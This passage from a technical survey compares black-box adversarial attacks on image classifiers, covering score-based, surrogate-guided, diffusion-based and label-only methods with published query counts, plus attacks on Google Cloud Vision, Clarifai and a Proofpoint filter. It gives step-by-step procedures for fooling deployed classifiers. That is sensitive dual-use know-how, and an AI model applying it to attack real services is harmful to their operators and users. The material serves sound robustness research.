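BruSLeAttack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) makes the search for a small set of pixels more efficient. It generates an image of random colours and then searches only for which of its pixels to copy into the original, so it doesn't have to search over colours. It uses a Bayesian method to estimate how useful each pixel is likely to be, and updates these estimates as new scores arrive. Pixels that helped in earlier queries are more likely to stay, on the assumption that a pixel's past effect predicts its effect in new combinations.

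### When recombining candidates helps

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is a targeted attack that uses a population to search for perturbations that can affect the whole image. It starts with several noisy copies of the original and rates each by the log of the target class's probability minus the log of the other classes' combined probability. It always keeps the best copy for the next generation. To fill the remaining places, it repeatedly picks two parents, favouring those with better ratings, and takes each value in the child from one parent or the other. It then adds a little random noise to the child and clips the result to the perturbation budget.

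GenAttack used 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on ImageNet and more than 2,000 times fewer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. ZOO uses a very large number of queries, and the two attacks differ in many ways besides the mixing of parents, so these ratios don't show that mixing helps.

Simple arithmetic suggests that mixing two parents often won't help. Suppose one parent lowers the margin by 0.08 through changes to the top of the image, and the other lowers it by 0.06 through changes to the bottom. If these effects add up, a child with both sets of changes would lower the margin by 0.14. But a child that takes each value from either parent at random keeps about half of each set, so it lowers the margin by only 0.07 on average. With thousands of values, nearly every child will be close to that average and worse than the better parent.

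Recombination is more promising when children inherit whole regions and the effects of those regions are largely independent. A population can also help when a search that keeps only its best image is likely to get stuck, as in single-pixel attacks, where good positions may be far apart. For whole-image perturbations, a single candidate seems to be enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that two attacks based on evolution strategies averaged 270 and 417 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 73 for Square Attack.

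### Comparing the published figures

The table below shows results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet from 2017 to 2019, not current rankings. Each figure comes from the paper that introduced the attack, except the NES figures, which come from Ilyas and colleagues' comparison with bandits. In the last column, each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Model | Perturbation budget | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all images |
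|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Inception v3 | L-infinity 0.05 | 77.8% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| Bandits | Inception v3 | L-infinity 0.05 | 95.4% | 1,117 | 1,526 |
| Moon and colleagues' corner search | Inception v3 | L-infinity 0.05 | 98.5% | 722 | 861 |
| SignHunter | Inception v3 | L-infinity 0.05 | 98% | 579 | 767 |
| Square Attack | Inception v3 | L-infinity 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 | 226 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | L-infinity 0.05 | 100% | 73 | 73 |
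| SimBA, single pixels | ResNet-50 | No fixed limit; mean L2 norm 3.98 | 98.6% | 1,665 | – |
| SimBA, DCT | ResNet-50 | No fixed limit; mean L2 norm 3.06 | 97.8% | 1,283 | – |
| One-pixel attack | AlexNet | One pixel, any colour | 16.0% | Up to 40,400 per run | – |

The Inception v3 rows are roughly comparable. They share a perturbation budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, but they come from different samples of images and different copies of the network. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the earlier attacks, bandits averaged 957 queries and SignHunter averaged 471. Square Attack's lead is much larger than these differences.

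The SimBA and one-pixel rows can't be ranked against the others, because SimBA had no fixed perturbation limit and could use up to 20,000 queries, and the one-pixel attack solves a different problem. GenAttack's ratios to ZOO don't belong in this ranking either, because they describe targeted attacks. The SimBA paper gives the DCT version's average query count as 1,232 in the text and 1,283 in the table.

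The results a paper reports for a competitor's attack can be especially misleading. When Guo and colleagues ran bandits with its default settings on ResNet-50, it performed far worse than SimBA. But when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks under a shared L2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries, bandits succeeded on 93.2% of images with an average of 939 queries. The DCT version of SimBA succeeded on 87.3% with an average of 582, and Square Attack succeeded on 99.3% with an average of 616.

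Poor tuning probably explains why the bandits attack did so badly in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's tests. It succeeded on only 5% of CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 12 on a scale from 0 to 255. Moon and colleagues got 38.6% with a budget of 8, against an adversarially trained network that should have been much harder to fool. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had tuned the attack on an artificial objective, while Moon and colleagues tried many settings for the task. An attacker who can't see the model may need extra queries for such tuning, and published query averages leave these out. SignHunter has nothing to tune, and the corner search and Square Attack have one main setting each.

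Software errors can also affect reported results. The original bandits code skipped a normalisation step when checking which images were correctly classified. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this, the attack's failure rate on VGG-16 fell from the published 8.4% to 2.0%.

Square Attack isn't the best choice for every task. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L2 budget of 5 and up to 60,000 queries, it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for bandits and 25.5% for SimBA. The lowest average query counts also depend on a large perturbation budget. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 allows visible changes, and reducing it to 4/255 (about 0.016) raised Square Attack's average on ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 652.

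## Combining the target's scores with a surrogate or generative model, 2019 to 2026

Square Attack relies on general facts about images and convolutional networks, so its first proposals are not tailored to the picture being attacked. An attacker who has a model similar to the target, called a surrogate, can compute the surrogate's gradient for that picture, use it as a starting guess, and check the guess against the target's scores. Papers usually call these combined attacks black-box, though many would count as gray-box under NIST's definition because the surrogate has learned from data like the target's.

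Suppose the surrogate's gradient points toward darkening the cat's ears. The attacker submits a slightly darker version and checks the target's margin. If the margin falls, the attacker keeps darkening the ears, and if it rises, the attacker lightens them. The surrogate's gradient is therefore just as useful when it consistently points in the wrong direction.

A pure transfer attack has no such correction. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines it as one in which the attacker designs the whole perturbation on surrogates without querying the target. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, calls these attacks non-interactive.

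### Weighting the surrogate's gradient

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, modified the random-direction estimates behind NES. In their method, P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), every direction that the attacker tests leans towards the surrogate's gradient:

u = √λ × v + √(1 − λ) × r

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and r is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to it. λ runs from 0, which gives v no weight, to 1, which gives v all the weight.

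The best weight depends on α, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attacker can't see the target's gradient but can estimate α from scores:

1. Submit the image with a tiny step along v. The change in the objective, divided by the step size, is the target's slope in that direction.
2. Submit ten images with tiny steps in random directions. The squared slope along a random direction averages 1/D of the gradient's squared length, where D is the number of values in the image. Multiplying the average squared slope by D and taking the square root therefore gives the length.
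3. Divide the slope from step 1 by this length. If the result is negative, reverse v.

The length changes slowly, so the attack repeats step 2 only once every ten iterations.

Cheng and colleagues then derived the λ that makes the gradient estimate as accurate as possible with q queries:

- λ = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2)
- λ = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2)
- otherwise, λ = (1 − α²)[α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1] / [2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1]

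For an Inception v3 image, with 268,203 values and 50 queries per estimate, λ reaches 1 when α is only 0.019, an angle of 88.9 degrees. The attack then uses the surrogate's gradient and skips the 50 queries. The threshold is low because 50 purely random directions give a cosine of only about 0.014. If α is 0.015, λ is 0.025 and the combined estimate has a cosine of about 0.016, slightly better than either source alone.

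In the main test, the surrogate was ResNet-152 and each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the success rate of untargeted attacks and the mean number of queries used by the successful ones. "Tiles" means the random part of each direction gave neighbouring pixels the same change, as in the bandits attack.

| Target | Random directions | With surrogate | Random with tiles | Tiles and surrogate |
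|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 98.1%, 745 | 99.1%, 910 | 99.1%, 649 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 331 | 100%, 372 | 99.8%, 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 673 | 99.6%, 265 | 99.7%, 429 | 99.6%, 232 |

The surrogate saved a smaller share of queries when the attack already used tiles, probably because the surrogate and the tiles supply some of the same information. The L2 budget was loose, at about 16 for Inception v3 and 12 for the other two, so these counts aren't comparable with earlier results for a budget of 5.

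Choosing the weight λ on the surrogate's gradient well made a large difference. With λ fixed at 0.5, P-RGF needed 1,119 queries on Inception v3 and succeeded on 96.5% of images, a lower success rate than with no surrogate. The surrogate's gradient also agreed less with the target's as the attack went on, so a weight that suits the first steps is too high for later ones.

### Searching along reference gradients

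Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, went further and replaced the random directions in the bandits attack with the gradients of a few "reference models". The bandits attack keeps a running estimate of the target's gradient, and *Subspace Attack* corrects that estimate only along the reference models' gradients. In each round, the attacker picks a reference model at random, switches off a random share of its internal units, and computes its gradient at the current image. The other steps of the bandits attack stay the same.

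On a CIFAR-10 network, the attack averaged 392 queries and failed on 0.3% of images, compared with 713 queries and 1.2% for bandits. Its median was 60 queries, compared with 266 for bandits. On Inception v3, it averaged 462 queries, compared with 887 for bandits. The improvement was smaller for targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, where it averaged 4,360 queries and bandits averaged 5,003.

Switching off units, a technique called dropout, addresses a weakness of searching only along reference gradients. If the target's gradient is nearly perpendicular to all of them, no combination of them will help. Switching off different units produces different gradients from the same few models. Yan and colleagues measured the effect while varying the reference models' training data:

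| Training images for the reference models | No dropout | Dropout of up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own 50,000 | 59 queries, 1.4% failures | 111 queries, 0.2% failures |
| 10,000 others | 239 queries, 3.2% failures | 212 queries, 0.3% failures |
| 2,000 others | 519 queries, 9.6% failures | 392 queries, 0.3% failures |

Without dropout, the attack using surrogates trained on only 2,000 images failed eight times as often as bandits, a method that uses no surrogate. Even these weak surrogates helped when dropout was added.

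### Learning to generate perturbations

Both methods use the surrogate's gradient at one image. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, Huang and Zhang (2019) describe this gradient as local and sometimes misleading. Their alternative, TREMBA, trains a generator on many images. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, z, and its decoder turns z into a perturbation within the L-infinity budget. Training adjusts both until the perturbations fool the surrogate.

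TREMBA attacks the target by starting from the encoder's z for the new image and running NES on z instead of on the pixels. Every candidate is then the kind of pattern that fooled the surrogate, and the search has far fewer numbers to adjust. AutoZOOM had also searched a compressed representation, but its decoder had been trained to rebuild ordinary images, not to fool a classifier.

Huang and Zhang compared the methods on three handwritten-digit classifiers, allowing up to 50,000 queries per image. If an attack failed on more images than the most successful attack did, they counted each extra failure as 50,000 queries when computing its average number of queries.

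| Attack | ConvNet1 | ConvNet2 | FCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97.9%, 4,380 | 90.3%, 5,428 | 99.98%, 1,183 |
| NES from a transferred perturbation | 98.7%, 2,113 | 90.2%, 4,691 | 99.99%, 818 |
| P-RGF | 68.5%, 16,135 | 39.9%, 29,692 | 90.4%, 8,289 |
| TREMBA | 98.0%, 1,064 | 92.6%, 1,359 | 99.75%, 470 |

P-RGF did much worse than plain NES, although the surrogate had the same architecture as ConvNet1. P-RGF should give the surrogate less weight when its gradient differs from the target's, so a misleading surrogate can't fully explain this result. The method may have misestimated how similar the gradients were, or its settings may have suited ImageNet but not digits.

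Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, also train a generator, but theirs adapts to each image and learns from earlier attacks. They call it the Meta Conditional Generator, which appears in benchmarks as "MCG". In training, a copy of the generator takes four steps towards fooling the surrogate on one image. After a batch of images, the program moves the shared generator part of the way towards the average of the copies. Once trained, the generator can be fitted to a new image in a few more steps.

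For each new image, the attack then works as follows:

1. Adjust the last three layers of the surrogate so that its outputs match the scores the target returned in previous attacks.
2. Use the adjusted surrogate to fit the generator to the new image.
3. Take a perturbation from the generator as the starting point for an existing search, such as Square Attack.
4. Record the target's scores for use in step 1 next time.

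On a CIFAR-10 network, this cut Square Attack's average from 227 queries to 40 and its median from 144.5 to 1. A median of 1 means that the first image submitted succeeded at least half the time, so in those cases the attack did not use the target's scores for that image.

The scores recorded from earlier attacks also contributed little. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, the generator's first attempt succeeded on 57.9% of images with a fixed surrogate and 60.1% with one adjusted to the target's scores. A simpler generator, trained only to imitate perturbations from a white-box attack, succeeded on 35.2%, so most of the gain in first-attempt success came from the training procedure.

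Yin and colleagues report that in targeted attacks on Inception v3, TREMBA succeeded on 13.3% of images, while MCG combined with a search called CG-Attack succeeded on 94.9%. But CG-Attack alone reached 91.0% with almost the same number of queries. TREMBA may also have done worse because it had a single surrogate, since Huang and Zhang had trained it on four for their own ImageNet tests.

### When the surrogate is a poor match

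The results above mostly assume a close match between the surrogate and the target. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that transfer experiments often give the attacker the target's training dataset and number of classes, and that this inflates success rates. Combined attacks can benefit from the same knowledge.

Yin and colleagues tested several weaker matches. In each row below, Square Attack had the same success rate with and without MCG, so the mean query counts are directly comparable.

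| Surrogate and target | Square Attack | With MCG |
|---|---|---|
| Same CIFAR-10 training data | 227 | 40 |
| Same ImageNet training data | 73 | 32 |
| Surrogate trained on CIFAR-10, target on CIFAR-100 | 104 | 48 |
| Trained on different ImageNet classes | 288 | 220 |
| Ordinary surrogate, adversarially trained target | 941 | 865 |

The saving shrinks from 83% in the first row to 8% in the last. In the fourth row, the two networks had each learned five classes, with none in common. SignHunter, which was already more efficient than Square Attack there, gained almost nothing from MCG. Its average query count rose from 142 to 161 on one target and fell by 3% to 7% on the other three.

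Adversarial training doesn't always remove the benefit of a surrogate. Yan and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Inception v3 using ordinary reference models and averaged 607 queries, compared with 931 for bandits. The mismatch between models may have hurt their attack less than it hurt MCG because their attack uses the target's scores to correct the direction in every round, while MCG mainly supplies a starting point.

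Scores can compensate for a poor surrogate only if they are informative, and a useful surrogate can help when the scores are noisy. When Cheng and colleagues attacked a network that randomly alters its inputs, a search using random directions succeeded on 19.5% of images. P-RGF, which also uses a surrogate's gradient, succeeded on 60.4%, because noise in the target's scores doesn't affect that gradient.

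### Searching inside a diffusion model

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, a public image generator, as its source of likely changes instead of a surrogate classifier. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent.

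The attack searches for changes to the latent while the model is removing noise:

1. Compress the photograph and run the last five of 20 denoising steps backwards, which gives a partly noisy latent. Tune the model so that denoising this latent would reproduce the photograph.
2. Search for a change to the latent that raises the log-probability of the runner-up class, moving no number by more than 0.1. For each query, decode the changed latent into an image and submit it to the target. Stop when the label changes or this round's queries run out.
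3. Remove one step's worth of noise, using a prompt that names the original class. This pulls the picture back towards a natural-looking example of that class.
4. Search again as in step 2, and alternate denoising with searching until all five denoising steps are complete. Decode the final latent.

This makes six searches of up to 120 queries each, or at most 720 queries per image. Spreading the queries across searches worked better than using them all on the first noisy latent. With 360 queries, spreading them reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 21.8%, while using them all on the first latent reduced it to 34.5%. However, the limit of 0.1 applies separately to each search, so spreading the queries also allows more total change.

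Chen and colleagues adapted six pixel-space attacks for step 2. The strongest was ZOsignSGD, a relative of NES that uses one-sided differences and keeps only the signs of the estimated slopes. At 720 queries it reduced the targets' average accuracy to 12.1%, compared with 24.1% for Square Attack and 70.8% for SimBA. This ranking is very different from the one in pixel space. Square Attack's squares suit filters that slide over pixels, but that advantage may not carry over to latents. SimBA changes one number at a time, which is slow when each search has only 120 queries.

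The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven targets: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixer networks. The table gives average accuracy under attack and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. Lower values of both are better for the attacker.

| Attack | Maximum queries | Accuracy | FID |
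|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| ZOsignSGD, unguided | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| ZOsignSGD, unguided | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| ZOsignSGD, searching over prompts | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| ZOsignSGD, weak runner-up guidance | 725 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| ZOsignSGD, strong runner-up guidance | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

At 720 queries, the unguided attack beat APA-GC on all eleven targets except the transformer Swin-B, but at 360 queries it was weaker on average. APA-GC's figure is an average over surrogates, so an attacker with a well-chosen surrogate might do better. Chen and colleagues' method also beat a label-only attack, but they did not compare it with P-RGF, the Subspace Attack, TREMBA or MCG. Their results therefore show that scores plus a diffusion model can beat a surrogate alone, but not whether that combination can beat scores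 plus a surrogate.

Runner-up guidance uses the score vector a second time. Before each denoising step, one extra query identifies the current runner-up. The diffusion model then predicts the noise three times: with no prompt, with the original class as the prompt, and with the runner-up as the prompt. The attack combines the predictions:

noise = none + w × (original − none) + s × (runner-up − none)

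The term with w keeps the picture close to its original class, and the term with s pulls it towards the runner-up class. The weight w is 2.5, while s is 1.5 for weak guidance and 2.5 for strong.

Guidance does little without the search. On ResNet-50 with 360 queries, accuracy was 85.2% with weak guidance alone, 20.8% with the search alone, and 14.2% with both. The alternative in the table keeps the original prompt but uses 61 queries per step to look for a small change to its numerical encoding. This hardly affects FID, but ZOsignSGD would have done better using those queries on the latent.

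Chen and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained networks. The unguided attack left 9.6% accuracy on average at 720 queries and strong runner-up guidance left 5.5%, compared with 16.5% for APA-GC. Adversarial training gave only slight protection. Three of the four networks are versions of Inception v3, and they kept 7.0% to 10.1% accuracy against the unguided attack, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary Inception v3. These networks had trained on single-step pixel perturbations, a fairly weak form of the defence, and the diffusion attack can make larger changes than any they had learned to resist.

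### Whether the image still shows its original class

The limit of 0.1 applies to the latent, and nothing limits the change in the pixels. The unguided images at 720 queries had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.28 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.07 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. Over a 224 × 224 image, that is an L2 norm of roughly 27, more than five times the budget of 5 that Andriushchenko and colleagues used to compare bandits, SimBA and Square Attack. A typical change of 0.07 would also exceed an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

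Much of this difference comes from compressing and rebuilding the picture. The SimBA version, which usually fails to change the label, still produces an L2 norm of about 23. But a pixel limit applies to all changes, whatever their source, so most of these images would count as failures under the earlier rules, however natural they look. The 12.1% accuracy here and a success rate under a pixel limit measure performance on different tasks, so comparing them can't establish which attack is stronger.

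A small pixel budget also makes it fairly safe to assume that an altered cat picture still shows a cat. Without that limit, somebody has to check what each picture shows. FID can't replace that check, because a set of convincing spaniel pictures could score well even if half of them showed the wrong breed. Measures that compare each image with its original are more relevant, and by those measures runner-up guidance moves the pictures further from their originals. The average LPIPS distance, which is calculated from a neural network's internal features, rose from 0.107 without guidance to 0.164 with strong guidance.

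In the examples Chen and colleagues inspected, the changes mainly affected fine textures and mostly preserved the object, its pose and the background. This is reassuring for a van or a tank, but fine texture may distinguish two breeds of dog, and the runner-up is often a similar class. They acknowledge that guidance at large scales can introduce features of the competing class. At the strong setting, the runner-up's prompt has the same weight as the original's, so the new label may be correct in some of the additional successes. They did not ask people to label the images. Asking volunteers to choose between the original class and the runner-up for each image would show how many of the successes behind the 6.1% result are real mistakes by the classifier.

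## What full scores are worth compared with partial scores or labels alone

Most of the attacks described so far use a score for every class. A service can return less, such as scores for only the few most likely classes, scores rounded to two decimals, or just a label. How much this hinders the attacker depends on the goal, because forcing any wrong label takes much less information than forcing a specific one.

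### The top few scores

An untargeted attacker loses almost nothing when a service returns only the top two scores instead of all 1,000. As long as the classifier still labels the image correctly, the top score is the true class's probability, which is the only score SimBA uses. The untargeted Square Attack uses only the margin between the top two scores.

Reaching a chosen target is harder. If the attacker wants "fox" and the service returns only "cat, 0.665", the attacker can't tell whether "fox" is rising. Ilyas and colleagues got round this by starting from an image of the target class, so that the target was on the list from the beginning, and gradually turning it into the original picture:

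1. Take a photograph of a fox and clip it so that no value differs from the cat picture by more than 0.5.
2. Use NES to estimate how the "fox" score responds to each value, and move the image to raise that score. If the move would push "fox" off the list, try a smaller one.
3. Tighten the limit slightly, by 0.001 at first, and clip the image again. If no move keeps "fox" on the list, loosen the limit and tighten it in smaller steps.
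4. Stop when the limit reaches the perturbation budget and "fox" is the top label.

When the list has only one entry, the target has to stay in first place throughout, so the attacker can always see its score.

The table shows results for targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The last column uses Google's former price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
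|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 |

The attack needed about four times as many queries when the attacker saw only one score instead of all of them. With labels alone, it needed 54 times as many queries as with one score, although the label-only figures come from 100 images instead of 1,000, and later label-only methods need far fewer queries. Seeing a few more scores than one may not help much. In an earlier version of the study, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), the attacker saw the top ten scores and succeeded on 95.5% of images.

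Few researchers have worked on short lists since. *SoK* covers 164 black-box attacks published up to 2023, and only this one was designed for a list of top scores. For the survey, Suya, Suri and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks in which the model returns only the top label and its score. With up to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the NES method but mostly lost to SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the target as the top label without using its score. An attacker can always ignore the score, so the published score-based methods must have used it poorly.

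### Rounded scores

Rounding the scores weakens attacks more, especially those that compare nearly identical images, as Bhagoji and colleagues found with two-decimal scores. The effect is greatest at the start of a search, when a confident classifier's rounded scores may not change at all. But if "cat" and "dog" are tied at 0.50 each, a shift of only 0.04 in the logit gap between them changes 0.50 to 0.51.

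An attacker who sees rounded scores may do better to start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, find a point between it and the original where two classes tie, and search from there. A label alone is the coarsest form of rounding, and most label-only attacks work near such a tie.

### Making a score out of labels

Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack follows the same steps as their attack on short lists but builds a substitute for the missing score. The attacker makes 50 copies of the current image, adds faint random noise to each (at most 0.001 per value), and uses the fraction that get the target label as the score. If the target is "fox" and 35 of the 50 copies get that label, the score is 0.70. If a slightly different image gets 41, its score is 0.82, which suggests that it lies further inside the "fox" region. When a service returns a ranked list of labels without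 scores, a copy counts for more the higher the target ranks.

Estimating a score from the share of 50 noisy copies that get a given label takes many queries and is imprecise. NES compares 50 images to estimate one gradient, so with 50 copies of each, every gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries. If the true share is 0.70, chance alone would often shift the measured share to as low as 0.63 or as high as 0.77. If all 50 copies get the same label, the score is 0 or 1 and gives the attacker no direction, so the image has to stay close to the decision boundary.

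### Following the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, did without a substitute score. Score-based searches usually start at the original image and look for a way across the decision boundary within the perturbation budget. Their Boundary Attack starts on the far side, with a perturbation that is much too large, and shrinks it:

1. Find an image with a wrong label. For an untargeted attack, try random noise. For a targeted attack, use a photograph of the target class.
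2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same, and submit the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly towards the original and submit it again. Keep the new position if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
4. Adjust the step sizes. Next to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, make them smaller. Shorten the steps towards the original if they fail too often.
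5. Stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final perturbations had a median squared size less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, but finding them took about 1.2 million queries per image. Attackers who only need a convincing picture can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the image clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

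The Boundary Attack discards every step that lands on the correct side, although those failures show which way the boundary faces. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used them to estimate a direction:

1. Use a binary search between the misclassified image and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary. For a 224 × 224 image, this takes about 26 queries.
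2. Submit about 100 copies of that point, each moved a tiny distance in a random direction. Give a direction +1 if the copy keeps a wrong label and −1 if it gets the original label back, then subtract the average of these numbers from each. Multiply every direction by its number and add up the results. The sum points roughly away from the boundary, deeper into the wrong region.
3. Move the image that way. In round t, start with a move of 1/√t times the current distance to the original, and halve it until the image has a wrong label.
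4. Return to step 1. The number of copies grows in proportion to √t, so later estimates are more accurate.

At the boundary, a label is nearly as useful as a score for estimating the gradient in step 2. If the point lies exactly on a flat stretch of boundary, the squared cosine between the label-only estimate and the true gradient is about 2/π, or 64%, of what full scores would give. With 100 directions on a 224 × 224 image, the cosine is 0.021 instead of 0.026. A label-only attack needs extra queries to reach the boundary, return to it after every move, and work inwards from a large perturbation.

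The table gives the median L2 norm of the perturbation on 100 ImageNet pictures, again with ResNet-50 as the target.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

With an L2 budget of 5, HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, would have succeeded on fewer than half of these images after 1,000 queries. Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 616 queries under that budget and succeeded on 99.3% of its images. But label-only methods kept improving. Mahmood and Rathbun report that SurFree, from late 2020, can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer.

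### Scores against labels in pixel space

*RayS* (2020) is probably the closest label-only counterpart to Square Attack. It considers only directions that change every value by the same amount, up or down, and flips the signs in smaller and smaller blocks, much as SignHunter does. But while SignHunter checks whether a flip improves the scores, RayS checks whether it shortens the distance to the decision boundary, which an attacker can measure from labels alone by binary search. To save queries, RayS first tests each new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the label there is still correct, the direction is no better, and RayS drops it after one query.

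The next table compares success rates and mean queries for untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

| Target | Square Attack (scores) | RayS (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100%, 73 | 99.8%, 574 |
| Inception v3 | 99.7%, 197 | 98.9%, 748 |

Without scores, the attacker needed about eight times as many queries on ResNet-50 and four times as many on Inception v3, but still succeeded on almost every image. The two columns come from separate papers with different samples of images, so the ratios are rough.

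The choice of label-only attack can matter more than the missing scores. In the same ResNet-50 test, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% of images. This is hard to reconcile with Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's own results, where the attack's median L-infinity perturbation on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries. At that median, more than half of their images should have been within the 0.05 budget. Differences in settings or starting images may explain the conflict.

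*RayS* also includes a direct comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. The targets were five networks trained to resist attack. The table shows their accuracy under attack.

| Training method | RayS (labels) | SignHunter (scores) | Square Attack (scores) | Best white-box attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 54.0% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
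| TRADES | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 42.5% | 61.9% | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| Feature scattering | 44.5% | 67.3% | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 46.9% | 73.6% | 69.0% | 68.9% |

On the first two networks, the scores gave the attacker a small advantage at this high query limit. On the other three, the label-only attack, RayS, was much stronger than the score-guided attacks and even the white-box attacks. The scores of these networks are probably a poor measure of how close an image is to the boundary, so they mislead the search, whereas RayS measures that distance directly. Scores therefore help an attacker only if they reliably indicate where the boundary is, and a network that withstands score-guided attacks may still be easy to fool.

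### The comparison in a diffusion model's latent space

Scores had a much larger advantage in a more recent comparison. Chen and colleagues' 2026 attack searches the latents of a diffusion model. They adapted HopSkipJump to search the same latents and ran it against ResNet-50. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Queries per image | Score-based search | Label-only search |
|---|---|---|
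| 360 | 20.8% | 37.9% |
| 720 | 10.3% | 39.4% |
| 1,440 | – | 41.8% |
| 3,600 | – | 41.3% |
| 7,200 | – | 45.2% |

The label-only search left the model more than four times as accurate as the score-based search did, even with ten times as many queries. But its results got worse as it used more queries, which should not happen in a search that keeps its best result.

Chen and colleagues trace this to how they saved the images. An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving can shift a value by up to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. HopSkipJump finishes on the decision boundary, where a shift this small can restore the original label, and many of its examples reverted. Extra queries moved the images closer to the originals, which made more of them revert.

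The failure is real because an attacker usually has to deliver a file, but it means the 45.2% doesn't measure how often the label-only search failed to find a wrong label. The attacker could round each candidate to 8 bits before submitting it, or stop slightly inside the wrong region, and either change might close much of the gap. The pixel-space results are therefore better evidence of how much scores help, though they concern a different kind of perturbation.

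A surrogate model can supply some of the information that labels leave out. In *BlackboxBench*'s tests, the strongest label-only attack, CISA, and the strongest score-based attack, MCG, both used a surrogate model.

### Tests on commercial services

Researchers disagree about what real attackers can see. Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that scores are rarely available in practice, and gave self-driving cars and voice assistants as examples of systems that reveal only a decision. *SoK* considers short lists of scores the most likely case for online services.

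Ilyas and colleagues attacked such a service, Google Cloud Vision, in 2018. It returned lists of varying length, its scores did not add up to one, and Google had published no complete list of labels. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that looked like a group of skiers but got the label "dog" with a score of 91%. The L-infinity budget was 0.1, twice what they used in their ImageNet tests. They describe only one picture, which is too few to estimate how often the attack would have worked.

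Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One model recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. The attack found adversarial examples for both models. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most were far larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

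*SoK* reports that by 2023 Clarifai's models returned scores for at most 200 classes, while Google drew its labels from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Services shorten their lists mainly to save bandwidth, and few customers would want the remaining scores. A shortened list is still enough for an untargeted attack that needs one or two scores.

Scores can also leak from systems that were never meant to publish them. In 2019, security researchers found that a Proofpoint email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed (CVE-2019-20634). They could train a copy of the filter on these scores and study the copy to learn which emails would score well.

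### Whether to withhold scores

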